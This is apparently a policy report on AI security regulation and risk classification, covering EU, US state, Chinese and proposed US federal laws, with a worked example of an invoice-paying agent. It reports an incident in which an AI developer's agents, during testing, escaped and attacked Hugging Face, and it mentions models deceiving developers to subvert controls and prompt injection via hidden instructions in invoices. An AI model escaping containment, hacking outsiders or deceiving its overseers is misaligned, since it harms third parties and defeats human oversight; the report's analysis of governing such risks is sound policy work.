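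Providers have had to comply with these duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model for that evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets fines for intentional or negligent breaches at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

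"Adequate" is no more precise than "appropriate". Without a harmonised standard, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed it. However, the code has a weaker legal effect than a standard because, according to the Omnibus, such codes do not grant a presumption of conformity.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act might apply to the kind of incident that happened in 2026, because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If a company's unreleased model escapes from a test, lawyers could argue either that Article 55 applies or that it doesn't. The duty is easier to apply to a model that its provider already sells and continues to test.

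### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Its main duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight, and which cybersecurity practices protect its unreleased model weights. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

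SB 53 covers what developers do inside the company, which most of the EU's high-risk rules do not. But each developer writes its own requirements in a framework. The more it promises there, the harder the framework would be to follow and the more penalties the developer would risk. The law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an independent audit.

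Its incident-reporting requirement is also narrow. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July injured nobody, so on a literal reading it would be reportable only if it met the conditions on deception.

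New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like the Californian law, it requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but they have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

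Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The value of the audits will depend on the criteria the auditor uses. If those are mainly the developer's own promises, a clean report will show that the company kept them, but readers will still have to judge whether the promises were good enough.

Two other California bills concern AI auditors and certifiers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Neither text would require developers to undergo audits or meet security requirements. Both would help an audit mandate work, because compulsory audits do little good if anyone can call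 themselves an auditor.

Congress could override some state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that a reworked federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override only those that are less strict.

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been binding since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

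The Chinese word for "security" also means "safety", and in these rules it includes political and social control. Providers prepare for the assessment using *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), a detailed technical document that later became a national standard. The 2024 document requires the provider to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The standard is formally voluntary, but a provider that needs the regulator's acceptance has good reason to follow it.

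A 90% pass mark is far easier to test than an "appropriate level". It shows that a government can make market access depend on a numerical test of an AI system's behaviour. However, the test mainly covers what a model writes, so an agent could answer all 1,000 questions acceptably and still send money to the wrong account.

China's Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for the most serious violations. Separate rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026, and ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable humanlike custom agents, as the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). Those rules address the dangers of artificial companions and do not set security requirements for agents that run code or make payments.

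### Autonomy in these laws

None of these laws grades AI systems by autonomy and sets stricter security requirements for the higher grades. The EU AI Act comes closest. Its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", and Article 14 requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be proportionate to its autonomy, among other factors. The Commission may also consider a model's autonomy and access to tools when it decides whether the model poses systemic risk.

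Autonomy has little effect on who must meet the EU's security duties, though. An agent with unrestricted access to a company's bank account is not high-risk under Annex III for that reason alone, because the annex lists areas of use rather than what a system has the power to do. A hiring system that ranks candidates for a manager and one that rejects them by itself must normally meet the same Article 15 requirements and undergo the same self-assessment, although the second needs stronger oversight.

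The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in its list of codes for the technologies a notified body is competent to assess. This will help a provider find a qualified assessor for an agent, but it does not require the provider to use one. In California, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Autonomy helps define the harm in that law, but the developer's duties do not increase with the model's autonomy.

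### The laws against the four conditions

The table judges each law, as a security rule, against the four conditions for a mandatory, auditable standard.

| Law | Defined set | Pass or fail | Right to check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes, by use or product | Weak without a harmonised standard | Authorities may inspect; few systems need an outside assessment before sale | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
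| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (in force) | Yes, mainly by computing power | Weak: "adequate" protection | The Commission may evaluate the model | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Cyber Resilience Act (mainly from December 2027) | Yes, connected products | Partly, for conventional security | Authorities may inspect; some products need an outside body | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
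| California SB 53 (in force) | Yes, by computing power and revenue | Depends on the developer's own framework | No independent audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, large frontier developers | Depends on the developer's own framework | State oversight office, no annual independent audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, frontier developers | Depends on the audit criteria | Annual independent audit | Civil penalties |
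| China's generative AI rules (in force) | Mostly, public services | Yes for written answers, little for actions | Regulator reviews the service | Fines and suspension of the service |

The second condition is the least well met across the table. Legislators have specified whom they regulate and how large the fine can be, but for an agent's security they have mostly written "adequate" or "appropriate", or left the requirement to the developer. Tougher penalties would not fix that. An Illinois auditor in 2028 will need precise criteria, and the technical standards that could supply them are still voluntary.

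## How can a voluntary standard be made binding?

A government can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into law, requiring its suppliers to meet it, making it a condition of a licence or giving a regulator the power to impose it. It can also leave the standard voluntary and let courts make companies pay for damage they could have prevented by following it. These routes differ in who bears the cost, how fast the rule can change and who escapes it. The UK and Australia have written part of a security standard for connected consumer devices into law. Members of the US Congress have proposed bills that would apply the other routes to AI agents, but Congress had passed none of them by 4 December 2026.

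### Reference in legislation

A legislature can make a standard binding by copying its requirements into a law or by naming the standard in the law. Naming it leaves the technical detail to engineers, but legislators must then decide which edition applies. If the law names the 2026 edition, the requirement stays the same until legislators amend the law, even if attackers have found a way around it. If the law names whatever edition is current, a private standards body can change people's legal duties without a vote in the legislature. When a US federal agency adopts a standard by reference, it must adopt a specific edition, and later editions have no legal force until the agency adopts them too.

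Companies covered by the law pay for compliance and usually pass some of the cost on to customers. The law doesn't apply to products outside its definitions, and foreign sellers whom the regulator cannot reach can avoid it in practice.

### How connected devices went from advice to law

Internet-connected cameras, baby monitors and similar devices were notoriously insecure in the 2010s. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of them, largely by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. The UK's response began as advice and ended as law:

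1. In October 2018 the UK government published the *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*, which had 13 guidelines. No manufacturer had to follow it.
2. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and into a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The standard separated requirements from recommendations, so a manufacturer could claim to meet it and a laboratory could test the claim.
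3. In December 2022 the UK Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which lets ministers set security requirements for connected products.
4. Ministers set the first requirements in 2023, and manufacturers have had to meet them since 29 April 2024.
5. Australia followed with its Cyber Security Act 2024. Its rules for smart devices, which draw on EN 303 645, took effect on 4 March 2026, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026).

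Only three of the 13 guidelines became UK law. Manufacturers may not give every device the same default password. They must publish a contact for people who find security flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. This last rule is weaker than the original guideline, which was to keep software updated. The law sets no minimum period, so a manufacturer can comply by promising a short one. The government left out the other ten guidelines, including those on encrypted communication, safe storage of credentials, protection against software tampering and easy deletion of personal data. Australia's rules cover the same three subjects as the UK's.

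The three duties that remained are easy to check. An inspector can buy a device, look at its password and read the manufacturer's website in an afternoon. Deciding whether the device communicates securely requires laboratory tests and probably a debate about which encryption is good enough. Even so, the UK doesn't require an outside inspection before a device goes on sale. The manufacturer signs its own statement of compliance, and the regulator can later investigate and fine it up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

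Security standards for AI are about where those for connected devices were in 2020. The UK published a voluntary AI security code in January 2025, and ETSI issued a European standard based on it, EN 304 223, in January 2026, but neither the UK nor Australia has made the standard binding. For devices, binding rules took effect five and a half years after the voluntary code. At that pace, AI rules would take effect in mid-2030. Legislators might also make only some of the AI standard's provisions binding, as the UK did for devices. The AI standard addresses prompt injection, for example, but a duty to publish a contact for security reports would be much easier to enforce than a duty to resist that attack.

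### Public procurement

A government can also require a standard in its purchasing contracts. Suppliers pay for compliance at first, and taxpayers then pay through higher bids. An agency can update the rule quickly because it can change the wording in its next contract without legislation, although existing contracts normally keep their old terms. The requirement doesn't cover companies that sell nothing to the government.

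Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. The bill would give NIST a year to write standards for organisations that deploy AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). The standards would cover a continuous inventory of an organisation's agents and tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them, and federal civilian agencies would apply them to their own systems.

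The effect could spread beyond contractors, because a supplier that adds tamper-proof logs for the government has little reason to remove them for other customers. The bill is less suited to the incident that prompted it. Its sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In that attack a developer was testing its own agents, but the bill focuses on organisations that use agents in their work. Some of the bill's industry supporters, such as Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, sell security products and could gain customers from it. This makes their endorsement less informative, though it isn't an argument against the standards.

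### A licence before release

A licensing system makes a standard binding because a developer cannot release a model until an authority approves it, and the authority refuses models that fail the standard. The developer has to pay fees and, more importantly, wait for approval. The authority can tighten its conditions for new applicants fairly quickly, but changing a licence it has already granted is harder. Licensing does not cover developers below the size threshold. It also does not cover models that a company uses only internally, unless the law requires approval for internal use.

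Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill of this kind, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with a revised version of the FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only the MONITOR Act would require approval for every covered release. It would rely on private assessors called independent verification organisations, while the SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside the companies.

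Either arrangement needs enough competent people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a release gate is binding only to the extent that the government's testing centre can run it. If the centre could examine four models a year and developers submitted ten, it would have to delay six or approve them on thin evidence. The institute also points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market of assessors built from scratch. That seems right for now, but would be less convincing if many more companies crossed the threshold.

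A licensing law can also go out of date if legislators make its threshold too hard to change. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy before a powerful model could go on sale. The bill's threshold is based on computing power, and Congress would have to pass a joint resolution to change it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power would avoid testing until Congress lowered the threshold.

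Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes licensing AI companies as well as their riskier models. Under her framework, which is not yet a bill, AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. Charter fees would fund the authority, and companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it's unclear whether it would cover, say, a bank that trains its own models.

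Some observers think the US already licenses frontier models in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the administration's framework "voluntary" in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In June, the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An informal licence can delay a developer as long as a legal one. But if the criteria are secret, no independent auditor can tell whether a model should have passed.

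Anthropic's draft bill, which CNA describes based on Politico's reporting, would make it much harder for the government to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could choose and pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Requiring a court order would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but the threshold is so high that a repeat of the Hugging Face attack might not meet it.

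### A regulator with power to write standards

Congress can instead pass a short law and let a regulator fill in the requirements. The regulator normally publishes a draft rule, invites comments, responds to them and issues a final version, which companies can challenge in court. Companies pay to comply, and the public pays for the regulator's staff. Updating a rule this way takes months or years, which is slower than changing a contract but usually faster than passing another act. The regulator's rules cannot cover companies outside the limits that Congress set.

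Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who supports the FRONTIER Act, would rely on competing independent verifiers instead of fixed rules, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. Verifiers can change their methods between assessments, but someone still has to decide what result is good enough.

The FRONTIER Act would leave much of that decision to the developer. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the July version from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce with narrow rulemaking powers. The official would have 180 days to set rules for licensing verification organisations and minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. These requirements would specify what a framework has to cover, but not how secure a model has to be. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no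 binding federal safety standards.

The July version handles this problem better for the largest companies. According to an opinion newsletter, Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026), large developers would undergo annual independent audits of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large developers would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework itself is adequate. Very large developers are those with revenue above $5 billion that have also spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years. A company with $4 billion in revenue could therefore write a weak framework, follow it and pass its audit.

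The SAFE draft would give the government more control. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and its testing centre could limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities or set a required level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timing, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could start issuing emergency orders to halt models almost immediately, well before the standards meant to prevent dangerous systems were in place.

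The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to issue rules. Covered companies would have to keep the ability to slow or stop their systems, and the department could order them to do so after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers a system only if the computing to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer could therefore escape the rules during the most uncertain period, when a new model is finished but has earned nothing.

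### Liability and safe harbours

Liability makes a standard binding indirectly, because a court can use it as a benchmark for reasonable care, as lawyers expect courts to do with the October practices. If the company loses in court, it or its insurer pays, but the victim bears the loss until then. A court can consider a new standard without waiting for a legislature, but companies may wait years for a judgment that clarifies their obligations. Companies avoid paying if nobody can trace the damage to them or if they don't have enough money.

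The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in the autumn of 2026, would extend the main federal anti-hacking law to agents. MeriTalk reports that an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

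This bill might have reached the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and so knew they had some. The parties would then dispute whether OpenAI's isolation was reasonable, and without a binding standard each side would bring its own experts. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a related bill, Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would also let people sue over hacking by agents. The SAFE draft also includes liability for unintended actions a model takes against third parties.

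A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability for harm if it meets a stated standard. This gives companies a strong reason to adopt the standard even though it remains formally voluntary, but little reason to do more than it requires. Suppose an agent passes its audit and later leaks a customer's bank details through a flaw the standard doesn't mention. Under a complete safe harbour, the customer cannot recover the loss, even if the provider knew about the flaw.

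Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, takes a more moderate approach. It covers agents that consumers authorise to act for them on large online platforms, for instance by comparing prices and buying things. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that providers would register these agents with the Federal Trade Commission, protect users' data and keep real-time records of what the agents do. Certification by a recognised independent body would lead a court to presume that the provider had met its duties, but a customer could rebut that presumption with good evidence. Goodman also warns that verifying an agent's loyalty to its user is technically very hard, which makes a presumption safer than immunity.

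The Institute for Security and Technology argues that developers should be liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, because they would then face consequences for failing to meet their other obligations. It concedes that turning this principle into a workable legal standard is the hardest part.

### What the federal proposals cover

The table gives the position on 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | Status | Internal testing | Outside checks | State law |
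|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; summary of a revised version published in November | Emergency orders can reach development and internal use (July version) | Annual audits of large developers; licensed assessors for the largest | Stricter state laws survive in the revised version |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Approval is for release | Independent verification organisations | Stricter state laws survive |
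| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests before internal deployment | Government evaluators inside companies | Stricter state laws survive |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced in September | Mainly covers organisations that use agents | Standards for evaluating agents, no known audit duty | No known provision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July, in committee | Excludes incidents during structured testing | No known audit duty | No known provision |
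| AI AGENT Act | Discussion draft | Covers consumers' agents on large platforms | Independent certification | No known provision |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in autumn | Possibly, as liability depends on hacking and not on release | None; courts judge afterwards | State attorneys general can sue |

(Warner has used the name SAFE AI Act for a different proposal, under which NIST would lead the testing of models.)

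The most awkward gap is in the Kill Switch Act, which counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which began in such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Even the SAFE draft may not fully solve this problem. Testing a model before a company's own staff use it could reveal that the model is dangerous, but the model might escape during the test. Government evaluators on the premises would help only if they were also responsible for checking that the model is isolated. The FRONTIER Act looks more useful for reporting, because the July summary lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident, while California counts it only if it causes death or injury.

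Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The president has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Of the three main frontier bills, only the SAFE draft had a sponsor from each party in early December. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, had not joined the revised version.

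### The dispute over state law

The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". In November Trahan changed the bill so that federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed.

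The technology industry wants one set of AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is therefore poor evidence of the cost of complying with security rules.

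*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a better argument from Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive. He said that some state rules on online safety conflict, because they require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. A company cannot resolve this kind of conflict by following the stricter rule. But the state laws on frontier developers mostly don't conflict in this way. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will normally also meet California's 15-day deadline, and an audit for Illinois breaks no rule in New York or California.

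Opponents of overriding state law worry most about speed. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have put a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its broad override of state law made it harmful on balance. If Congress sets a weak standard and forbids states to improve on it, only Congress can fix it.

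In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The president then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would override state AI laws but also create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.

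A federal floor would avoid the worst of these problems, but someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Suppose a federal act required annual audits but allowed slower incident reports than New York does. A court that compared the two laws as a whole could strike down New York's deadline because the state requires no annual audit, while a court that compared them one requirement at a time would uphold it.

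## How can AI systems be sorted into risk classes?

A risk class groups AI systems by the harm they could cause and sets how strict their requirements are. Regulators can assign a system's class by its purpose, the amount of computing power used to train its model, the dangerous tasks the model can perform, the damage a security failure would do, or the attackers the system must withstand. The same system can be in the lowest class by one of these criteria and the highest by another.

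A hypothetical AI agent in a company's accounts department reads supplier invoices that arrive by email and pays them from the company's bank account, up to $5,000 each, without anyone's approval. It can pay at most 200 invoices a day, or $1 million in total. The company bought the agent from a small vendor, which rents the underlying model from a large AI developer. Anyone who knows the email address can send the agent an invoice, including one with a hidden instruction.

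### Intended use

The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by purpose. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on the providers of high-risk systems. Providers of chatbots and some other systems only have to make clear that people are dealing with AI, and providers of the rest have almost no duties under the Act. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that these classes come from an abstract assessment, in which the legislators and the Commission decided in advance which uses are dangerous. Sorting by purpose is practical because a regulator can usually see what a system is for without understanding how it works, and the purpose of a hiring tool, for example, stays the same when its vendor replaces the model.

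A stand-alone system is high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive and a system's class depends on its intended purpose, so adding a human approver is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk class.

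A provider can exempt a listed system that only does minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for somebody else's assessment, unless it profiles people. In the Commission's examples, software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for may qualify, but software that labels documents as "useful" or "less useful" to the decision-maker may not.

*Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not list paying invoices. The nearest entry covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, which the invoice agent does not do. The agent is also not a safety component of a regulated product. It therefore falls outside the high-risk class, even though it can move $1 million a day. A program that ranks job applicants is normally in that class, even if it cannot spend money.

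The omission follows from the Act's aims, which are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Credit scoring is on the list because it determines whether people can get money, housing or electricity, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that loses money to a fraudster suffers a different kind of harm. If the vendor added a feature that scored freelance suppliers' creditworthiness from their personal finances, the agent would probably become high-risk, even if its payment limit stayed the same.

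Under Article 7 of the Act, the Commission can add a use to the annex only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights matches that of the uses already listed. The Commission probably could not add invoice payments without new legislation.

### Training compute and company size

Because general-purpose models have many uses, legislators have mostly classified them by size. The EU sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training calculations, and California sets thresholds for computing and revenue.

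Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. A regulator can therefore use that estimate without testing the model. The revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies the cost of compliance.

Training compute and revenue are both imperfect measures of risk. Each year, a fixed compute threshold misses a larger number of dangerous models as training methods improve, and includes more ordinary ones as chips get cheaper. The EU partly corrects for this by letting providers argue that a model above the threshold is harmless and letting the Commission designate dangerous models below it. Revenue is an even weaker sign of danger, because a start-up's most powerful model may not have earned anything yet.

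The invoice agent falls outside these thresholds because neither the company nor the vendor trained a large model. The developer that rents out the model may well be above them, but its duties would concern the model, not whether somebody has connected it to a bank account.

### Dangerous capability

Some developers classify their models by what they can do in tests. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for significant help with known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for help with novel ones. These tests are more informative than a count of the calculations used in training because they measure dangerous capabilities directly.

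They still leave a lot to judgement. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic wrote that without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that it had not crossed CB-2. Another assessor might have decided that it had. Tests can also miss abilities that users later bring out with better tools. The developer usually runs the tests, interprets them and picks the class.

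On this basis the invoice agent takes the class of its model. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If the vendor moved the agent from an older model to Astra, the agent's class could rise even though its power over the bank account stayed the same. The scale also starts at harm far greater than the agent could do with that account. OpenAI calls harm severe when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. At $1 million a day, the agent would need more than 270 years to lose $100 billion.

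### Impact if security fails

For two decades, US federal agencies have rated their information systems by potential damage. They are required to use the method in NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), better known as FIPS 199, which companies can also adopt.

An agency considers three ways in which security can fail. Outsiders may read the information (a loss of confidentiality), somebody may alter or forge it (a loss of integrity), or the people who need it may be unable to get it (a loss of availability). The agency then rates the likely effect of each failure:

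- **Low** means a limited effect, such as a minor financial loss.
- **Moderate** means a serious effect, such as a significant financial loss, or significant harm to people that does not threaten their lives.
- **High** means a severe or catastrophic effect, such as a major financial loss, a primary function that the agency can no longer perform, or deaths.

Suppose the company that runs the invoice agent has annual revenue of $30 million. It lists the kinds of information the agent handles, gives each kind three ratings, and takes the highest rating in each column.

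| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and supplier emails | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Suppliers' bank details | Moderate | High | Low |
| Payment orders | Low | High | Low |
| **The agent as a whole** | **Moderate** | **High** | **Low** |

Confidentiality is moderate because a thief who reads suppliers' bank details can imitate those suppliers convincingly. Availability is low because staff can pay urgent invoices by hand for a few days. Integrity is high because an attacker who changes the account numbers can divert every payment. The maximum loss from this attack is the limit per payment, times the payments per day, times the days until somebody notices. If the accounts team checks the bank statement weekly, that is $5,000 × 200 × 5 working days, or $5 million, a sixth of the company's revenue.

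The last step, from the companion standard FIPS 200, is to take the highest of the three results. The invoice agent's results are moderate, high and low, so it is a high-impact system.

The result depends heavily on who owns the agent. For a multinational with annual revenue of $50 billion, the same $5 million is 0.01% of revenue. Its accountants could reasonably rate the integrity impact as low, which would make the agent a moderate-impact system at most. NIST intended ratings to vary with the organisation, as the security vendor Knox Systems points out. But two honest raters at the same company could also differ, because "major" has no dollar figure attached. NIST publishes suggested ratings for common kinds of government information, which leaves less room for disagreement, but there is no equally established catalogue for AI agents.

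Taking the highest rating is cautious, but it gives a system rated high only for integrity the same label as one rated high for everything. The operator of the first system may then pay for backup facilities it does not need, unless the rules allow adjustments.

FIPS 199 has a more serious gap for AI agents. It counts damage to individuals and to the organisation's own operations and assets but, read literally, not damage to another company. OpenAI could therefore have given a low rating to the test environment from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. A standard for agents would have to add harm to outsiders.

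### The attacker

Two other schemes start from the attackers that a developer must stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute RAND, sets out five security levels (SL) for protecting model weights. A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 is enough against professional hackers who make a modest effort, SL3 against criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 against the routine operations of leading state hacking units. SL5 is for those units' top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attackers at this level as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public.

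The other scheme is IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems. It has four levels, from accidental or casual misuse at SL1 to determined attackers with extensive resources and specialised skills at SL4. An operator can divide a plant into zones, so that the controls of a chemical reactor need SL3 and the canteen's till needs SL1. The standard also separates the level a zone needs from the level it has achieved, which gives an auditor something to compare. (RAND and the IEC both write "SL3" but mean different things by it, so a contract should name the scale.)

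Someone using an attacker scale still has to choose which attacker to prepare for, usually by considering what there is to steal. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which adapts the levels to research ideas, is explicitly conditional on that choice. It describes the protection a company probably needs if it wants to stop a given kind of attacker.

The company with the invoice agent holds no model weights, so RAND's specific protections are not meant for it, but RAND's ranking of attackers is still useful. A daily limit of $1 million could attract organised fraudsters, which suggests SL3 on RAND's scale. If the limit were $2,000, SL2 might be enough.

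Such scales are based on the assumption that only a capable attacker can do serious damage. That is less true of AI agents, because an amateur can attack one by emailing it an invoice that contains a hidden instruction. The scales are also of little use for control incidents, which by definition involve no attacker.

### One agent, five answers

| Basis | Class of the invoice agent | Would a $50,000 payment limit change it? |
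|---|---|---|
| Intended use (EU AI Act) | Not high-risk | No |
| Training compute and company size | Outside the thresholds | No |
| Dangerous capability | Same as the underlying model | No |
| Impact (FIPS 199) | High for the mid-sized company | Yes, for the multinational |
| Attacker (RAND's scale) | About SL3 | Possibly |

If a company raised the agent's limit from $5,000 to $50,000 per invoice, an attacker could steal ten times as much, but the agent's class would stay the same under the first three bases. Impact therefore looks like the best starting point for an agent's security requirements, and it can then guide the choice of which attacker to defend against. Impact is harder to check, however. A regulator can confirm a system's stated purpose or a developer's revenue from documents, but has to understand the company's finances and routines to know whether an impact rating is right.

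### Who chooses the class?

Under the EU AI Act, the provider normally classifies its own system, and it has a financial reason to choose a low class. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, cites studies for the Commission that estimated in 2021 that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for a single product in the first year.

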